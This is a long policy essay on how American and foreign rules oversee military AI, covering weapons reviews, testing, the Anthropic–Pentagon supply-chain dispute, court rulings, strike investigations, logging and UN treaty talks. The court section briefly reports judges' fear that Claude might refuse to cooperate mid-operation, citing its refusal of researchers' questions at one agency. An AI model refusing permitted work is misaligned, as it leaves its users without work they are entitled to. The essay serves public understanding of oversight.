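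Very little is public about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch said that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in January 2023 a defence official declined to comment on individual systems. The reviews might have been secret, or every weapon might have qualified for an exemption. A service might also have dropped autonomous projects to avoid the review, in which case the directive would have restrained the military without any visible sign.

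### Software that never fires a weapon

The directive covers only weapons. It may require six senior approvals for a munition that selects one truck on its own, but it requires none for software that proposes 1,000 trucks as targets to a tired officer, even if she accepts every one.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The case is strong where approvers do little more than accept what they see. But the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and if the same few officials had to approve each one twice, they would make over 600 decisions and might give each very little attention. A narrower rule that covers only software that nominates targets or recommends weapons for them seems better to me because, unlike a wrong spare-parts forecast, a wrong nomination can lead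 to an attack in minutes.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department saw no need to add cyber systems to it, because other policies already governed them.

The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI cover targeting software but aren't binding. A 2021 memo set them out as six tenets, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and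 ten projects can't represent 300. The staffing figure is less ambiguous, as the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

### The memorandum of June 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

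No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. By early December, there was still no public report of one. The Pentagon may have finished a text without publishing it. Until it publishes one, the 2023 version is the latest the public can read, and claims about what the update changes are guesses.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping rigorous testing, and it holds commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. Its policy section doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That action could come after an attack, so an officer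 could meet the definition by grounding a drone model that had already hit the wrong lorry.

American diplomats also helped to remove a human check on AI-selected targets from a UN draft in September. That might be a sign of a looser directive, although governments often reject international requirements that they still impose at home. The Pentagon also wouldn't need a looser directive to follow its April targeting doctrine, which describes possible AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The 2023 directive already permits supervised autonomy, with senior review for most offensive uses.

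The change may matter more for decision-support software. The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum told agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and guard against over-reliance on it. Trump's memorandum rescinded this guidance and ordered a replacement policy for national security systems within 90 days, plus a classified annex. Standard testing methods were due within 120 days, by 3 October, but officials have to publish them only "where appropriate".

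The update will also have to account for a new buyer, Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that the Pentagon planned to talk to Congress by 31 December 2026 about buying powers for the command. The 2023 directive binds every combatant command, but it names only Special Operations Command among the organisations that must submit new weapons for senior review, because that command has until now been unusual in developing its own.

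### How lawyers review a new weapon

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires reviews under its own rules. A review usually goes roughly like this:

1. Lawyers establish whether the item counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.
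2. They collect its technical description, test results and planned uses.
3. They check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one does with blinding lasers.
4. They apply the general rules, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target.
5. They approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

The third step is easy for the munition over the ten-kilometre square, because it carries an ordinary explosive that a lawyer can assess from the warhead's specification. The fourth step depends largely on software, so she needs test data to know how often the model confuses a launcher with a lorry, and that error rate changes with the terrain. A sensible approval might therefore limit the munition to areas without civilian traffic.

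Approval also doesn't establish that every use of a weapon is lawful. A rifle can pass a weapons review even though a soldier could murder someone with it. Similarly, lawyers can find that the munition has lawful uses without finding that its use in a particular commander's square is lawful.

Reviews of this kind suit equipment that stays the same. Suppose engineers retrain the munition because it keeps missing camouflaged launchers. The new version finds 90 percent of them, up from 60, but it also mistakes 8 percent of lorries for launchers, up from 3. On a flight past three lorries, the chance of attacking one rises from about 9 to 22 percent. The warhead, manual and product name are unchanged, and the engineers can truthfully report that detection has improved.

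American rules require a legal review when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but they don't specify how much retraining counts as a modification. The requirement that staff be able to reprogram a weapon quickly complicates this, because engineers who can quickly correct a dangerous error can also quickly field a version that no lawyer has examined. One practical answer is to run every version on the same stored test cases and agree beforehand which results, such as any rise in civilian misidentifications, trigger another legal review. The service would have to add cases over time, or engineers would end up training the weapon to pass those particular cases.

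It is also unclear whether targeting software needs an Article 36 review. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that some decision-support systems do, because "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon". I find this persuasive for software that nominates people as targets. A state that disagrees can decide that Article 36 does not cover the software and skip the review.

The Pentagon has shortened some reviews through a counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September and reissued in November. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials will issue interim or conditional approvals where tests suggest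 low or manageable risk.

Ten days is plenty of time to review a jammer that another service has already examined. It could be tight for a new gun whose classifier has to tell drones from light aircraft, though lawyers can delay the start of the ten days by insisting on proper test data. Many counter-drone weapons are supervised defensive systems, which are exempt from senior review, so most of the scrutiny they get comes from the ordinary legal and safety reviews that the memo speeds up.

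### What tests can find

Developers usually test a weapon in controlled conditions first. Operational testers then have ordinary troops use it in conditions close to combat. The directive requires tests in realistic surroundings against an opponent who adapts. For the truck-hunting munition, that might mean decoys, jamming, dust and launchers under nets. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour.

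Rare mistakes take many trials to measure. If the munition flies past 300 lorries without attacking any, testers can be 95 percent confident that it attacks fewer than about one in 100. To show with the same confidence that it attacks fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 passes without an error. Ukraine's 2026 guidance trial gave each company three attempts. Simulation can supply thousands more, but it includes only situations that its designers thought of. Testers can also stage the cases they fear most, such as an ambulance beside a launcher, and report those results separately so that a good average doesn't hide them.

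The person and the machine need to be tested together because their separate scores can mislead. Suppose software wrongly nominates 50 vehicles out of 1,000, and an officer judging images on her own is wrong 5 percent of the time. If her errors are independent of the software's, she will approve only two or three of the wrong nominations. If she accepts 90 percent of them, she will approve 45. Testing the officer and the software separately would produce the same scores in both cases. The directive requires evidence that operators can understand a weapon's interface and exercise judgment, but it does not require measuring how often they catch the weapon's errors. Even a good test doesn't help operators if its findings never reach them, as Hawley says happened with Patriot.

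Staffing also limits weapons testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, provides the Pentagon's independent check on weapons tests. Under Directive 3000.09, it sets standards for realistic tests and directs how the services retest a weapon when its software changes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

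Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026 it was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110, according to another GAO audit reported in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The services still test the other 95 or so themselves, and a service that wants a weapon quickly has less reason than an outsider to look for faults in it. Many of those programmes may contain no AI, however.

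The rules for testing are also uneven. GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with good practice in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback as the design changes. The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices. The policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. A targeting application bought as software could therefore come under better test rules than a drone containing similar software.

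### Britain, NATO, Israel, China and Russia

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to all AI in the Ministry of Defence, so a program that nominates trucks as targets needs an assessment of its ethical risks just as a drone does. The policy therefore covers the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. But the requirements are internal instructions, and outsiders can't normally see the assessments. Britain reviews new weapons separately under Article 36.

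NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover decision support as well as weapons, but set no error limits or minimum review times. NATO can apply them to what it buys for itself, including its version of Maven, but it has no power to stop a member from fielding a weapon that doesn't meet them.

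Israel has published nothing as detailed as the American directive. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, though it has told other governments that its lawyers review new weapons. Its clearest public rule on targeting software is the IDF's statement that analysts must examine each target independently. That is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, which doesn't cover such software. Soldiers' accounts from Gaza suggest that analysts didn't always follow the rule.

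China distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper for UN negotiators lists five characteristics of the unacceptable kind: they are lethal, no human controls them while they carry out the task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, almost every weapon is acceptable. The munition over the ten-kilometre square could be lethal, uncontrolled and impossible to recall, yet still count as acceptable because it looks only for launchers and doesn't learn in flight. China has not published a procedure like the American senior review.

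Russia's defence ministry adopted a policy on AI in weapons in 2022 and presented it to the same negotiators. Russia accepts that humans should keep control. It lists ways to do so, such as limits on targets, time and area, or an operator who can intervene, and lets each state choose among them. Russia could claim that even the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia was under human control, because a person had set its destination.

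The table below brings together the American mechanisms and, for decision-support software, the British one.

| Stage | Mechanism | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Guidelines on responsible AI and tests of the software; in Britain, JSP 936 | Poor detection in known conditions, missing plans for monitoring | Outdated records, and objects that the software never flags in use |
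| Approval-based | The same for software that nominates targets; a legal review and tests for the weapon that the approver fires | An unlawful munition, a confusing interface | Approvers who accept wrong nominations, review times of a few seconds, a lowered cut-off score |
| Autonomous: supervised defence of bases, ships and vehicles | Legal and safety reviews, operational tests; usually no senior review | Misidentifications that appear in tests, controls that crews can't work | Rare friendly aircraft, inattention after hours of waiting |
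| Autonomous: most other weapons | Senior review before development and before fielding, unless waived; legal review and operational tests | Weak engagement limits, known confusion between targets and civilian vehicles | Retraining that nobody calls substantial, situations that testers didn't imagine |

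## Legislatures, suppliers, investigations and treaty talks

The Pentagon itself runs most American checks on military AI. Its officials approve autonomous weapons, its lawyers review them, and the defense secretary can halve the office that oversees their tests. Legislators, suppliers, investigators and foreign governments can also try to restrain a military, but they differ in how much they can see and what they can force it to do.

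| Check | What sets it off | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The yearly defence bill, or a scandal | What the military reports, in public or in secret | Legal duties, spending limits, testimony |
| Supplier | A contract negotiation | Its own tests of the model, but often not the military's use of it | Very little after delivery |
| Investigation | Harm that becomes known | Whatever records survive | Compensation or new procedures, if a court or a senior official orders them |
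| Treaty talks | A diplomatic timetable | What governments choose to disclose | Nothing until states agree, and then only from those that join |

### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced most of the text as a separate bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

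The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09 but also lists what a system needs to make that judgment possible. People must be able to supervise the system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control. They must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record its target selection data and logic.

These rules could be hard for the munition over the ten-kilometre square to meet, because nobody can intervene once it loses its radio link. It might still comply if a timer that ends the search after two hours counts as a way of ending its operation. If a person must be able to stop it, the rules would exclude many of the drones that armies want for use where radio links are jammed.

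The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law, so the Pentagon couldn't drop it on its own. A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be especially useful because they include machine errors that someone caught and nobody outside the unit heard about. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

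The draft forbids using these technologies for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons. Like the earlier promises of human control, this ban doesn't cover the warning that leads to such a decision. AI could also help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would ban. The committee didn't set out to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

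None of this had become law by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That would tie the AI rules to a larger argument, in which Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the total defence budget and the response to possible new military action against Iran as the main points of contention.

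If Congress drops the rules from this year's bill, they could soon return. Democrats won both houses on 3 November and will take over the committees in January. Reed is in line to chair the committee that approved his text, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

Congress has strong powers, but it mostly sees what the Pentagon shows it. The attempt to obtain the Minab report through the same defence bill is an example. Congress's main achievement on AI and the use of force so far is the statement of policy on nuclear weapons.

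### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

A supplier can set conditions before it hands over its product. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its policy for military users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

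In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

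Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected instead to a company deciding the matter. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which an officer facing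 an attack would hardly have time to do.

The case for the Pentagon's position is democratic as well as practical. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and another company might use the same power to forbid a use that saves lives. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier may decline the government's business, but that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

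The weakness in this argument is that American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes the directive that restricts them. Under a contract that permits any lawful use, the department could therefore loosen its own rules without asking the supplier again.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Although that designation would treat Claude as a danger, he also threatened to treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national security requires.

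Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

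### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had misused the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She issued a permanent injunction.

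In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. The majority concluded that the government didn't have to show bad intent, and found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

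The appeals judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. They cited its refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had discussed what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how the military's model would behave.

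Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while her colleague Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao's description applies equally to every other large language model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

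The ruling could discourage other suppliers from setting conditions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now count as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

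### Can a supplier see what its model does?

Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits. Neither side disputes that the company can't read the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

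A supplier in this position learns about a breach only if somebody tells it, and even asking can cause trouble. After an Anthropic executive asked another software company about Claude's use in a military operation, Michael cited the conversation as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

A supplier has some influence over a model through training before delivery, and the appeals court relied on this when it called the company a risk. But training is an imprecise way to enforce a limit on autonomy. If software sends Claude an image to check whether a truck is a rocket launcher, the request doesn't show whether an officer will read the answer or a drone will act on it. A model trained to refuse when a drone will act on the answer would often refuse when an officer will read it.

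The supplier could see more if it ran the model on its own computers and had staff with security clearances read the records. The Pentagon would then depend on the supplier throughout an operation, which it was trying to avoid.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the administration's approach and referred to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). If the contract follows whatever policy is in force, the Pentagon could weaken OpenAI's limit through the directive it is now revising. The limit would be stronger if the contract locks in the policy as it stood at signing. Amodei, a competitor with an obvious interest, called the agreement's promised safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

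Anthropic's limits also didn't cover the approval-based stage. Under them, an officer could still use Claude to summarise the evidence for a strike and then approve the strike in 20 seconds. Villar objects that the company's red line makes human authorisation look like the central safeguard, when it may be only nominal. Most of the documented harm in Gaza and Iran followed decisions that people had formally approved.

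Anthropic has lost military business over the dispute, and Hegseth told the company that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. One supplier's refusal has little effect when the customer can buy elsewhere, but several large suppliers refusing the same use would be harder to replace.

### What happens after a wrong attack

Investigators can act only after harm has occurred, and only if they learn of it. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after the drone's operators mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's. The Pentagon at first defended the strike. It admitted the mistake nearly three weeks later, after journalists had visited the house and traced the driver's movements. The strike has no known connection to AI, but the operators' error resembles that of an approver who sees a label first and then looks for evidence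 to support it.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the others' assumptions, which could also help when a machine makes the recommendation.

The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who can demand documents and who reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on sensitive operations, but must tell Congress why.

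Courts can compel more, but they rarely do so in war. After American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued, denying the government's claim that the factory had links to terrorism. In 2010 the full appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it considered the decision to attack a political question that judges couldn't review. Families from Minab would probably face the same obstacle. Lawsuits can achieve more in policing, where Robert Williams reached a settlement with Detroit.

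### What a log has to hold

Suppose the truck carried drainpipes, and an investigator wants to know whether the approver exercised any judgement. The simplest log identifies her and shows that she approved the nomination 20 seconds after it appeared. It doesn't show whether she had already spoken to a unit near the road.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The screen as she saw it, with the date of each source | Whether she could have noticed that the evidence was old or thin |
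| The software version and cut-off score | Whether somebody had lowered the standard before the case reached her |
| Which files she opened, and when | Whether she looked beyond the summary |
| Her own answer before she saw the machine's | Whether she changed her mind to agree with it |
| Any check outside the system, and her reason for approving | Whether she had independent evidence |
| Her decisions on other cases, including planted errors | Whether she ever refused, and whether her refusals fell on the mistakes |
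| Orders on targets, deadlines and staffing | Whether her commander left her time to refuse |

The Senate draft requires only part of this, the records of the data and logic used to select targets. Those records would help explain why the software selected the truck, but not why the officer agreed.

Even a full log needs careful reading. If a file stayed open for 14 minutes, the official may have been studying it or may have been away from her desk. If the form requires a written reason, tired staff will start pasting the same sentence into every case, although an auditor can easily detect this. The form should also ask for a reason whether the official accepts or rejects the system's recommendation, which the British immigration tool does not do.

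Somebody outside the unit should hold a copy, so that the log can correct a mistaken first account, as the Vincennes tapes did.

### Blaming the last person

When a log names only one person, that person is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can take the blame for a system that other people designed and the operator barely controlled. The reprimand an Army board proposed after the second Patriot shootdown fits this description.

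The opposite failure is to spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held accountable. American diplomats say that commanders, operators, and those who design or approve a system remain accountable, but each of them can blame the others if a strike goes wrong.

Criminal law doesn't solve this problem. A commander can be guilty of crimes that she knew or should have known her subordinates were committing, but an approver who honestly believes a wrong label usually hasn't committed a crime, so there may be none for the commander to answer for.

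An investigator can do better by examining each decision separately. In the truck case, that means finding out who chose the cut-off score, who allowed 20 seconds per case, who knew the software confused pipes with launchers, and whether anyone told the approver. Dismissing the approver would leave the other three decisions in place for her successor.

### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

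The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The United States was among the countries that opposed the mandate, and the parties settled on the two-year compromise.

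The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In October, 163 states in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states are outside it. The resolution isn't binding, but it suggests that supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did. The United States and Russia would be unlikely to join.

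Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricting the rest. Its proposal would ban a sentry gun that shoots people by itself, but could allow a munition that searches for and attacks rocket launchers, with limits on its use.

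The United States argues that the law of war already requires human judgement, that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore those standards, and that people remain accountable anyway. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". American officials have a point that one standard can't suit both a counter-drone gun and a munition over a city, but a treaty could set different limits for each, as the Red Cross proposes. The Lieber Institute post is fairly sympathetic to the American position but warns that without safeguards such as minimum review procedures, the flexible standard could become a formality.

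Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control and says existing law is enough. When the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024, 166 states voted in favour and three, including Russia, voted against.

### Why advisory software mostly falls outside the talks

Villar quotes the negotiators' working definition of an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. Software like Lavender falls outside this definition because a person approves the attack, even if the approval takes a few seconds. The passage on human checks that American diplomats helped remove from the draft in September might have narrowed this gap in coverage.

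There are practical reasons for the omission. Armies use the same kind of software to plan fuel deliveries and to choose targets, and a foreign inspector couldn't easily tell which it was being used for. A treaty could instead regulate the decision, for example by requiring independent evidence before anyone attacks a person whom software has nominated as a target. Outsiders would still need access to the logs to verify compliance.

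The broader commitments are voluntary. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Endorsing states promise to involve senior officials in high-consequence uses and to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. Russia and China have not endorsed it, and no outside body checks whether endorsing states have trained the people who approve military AI.
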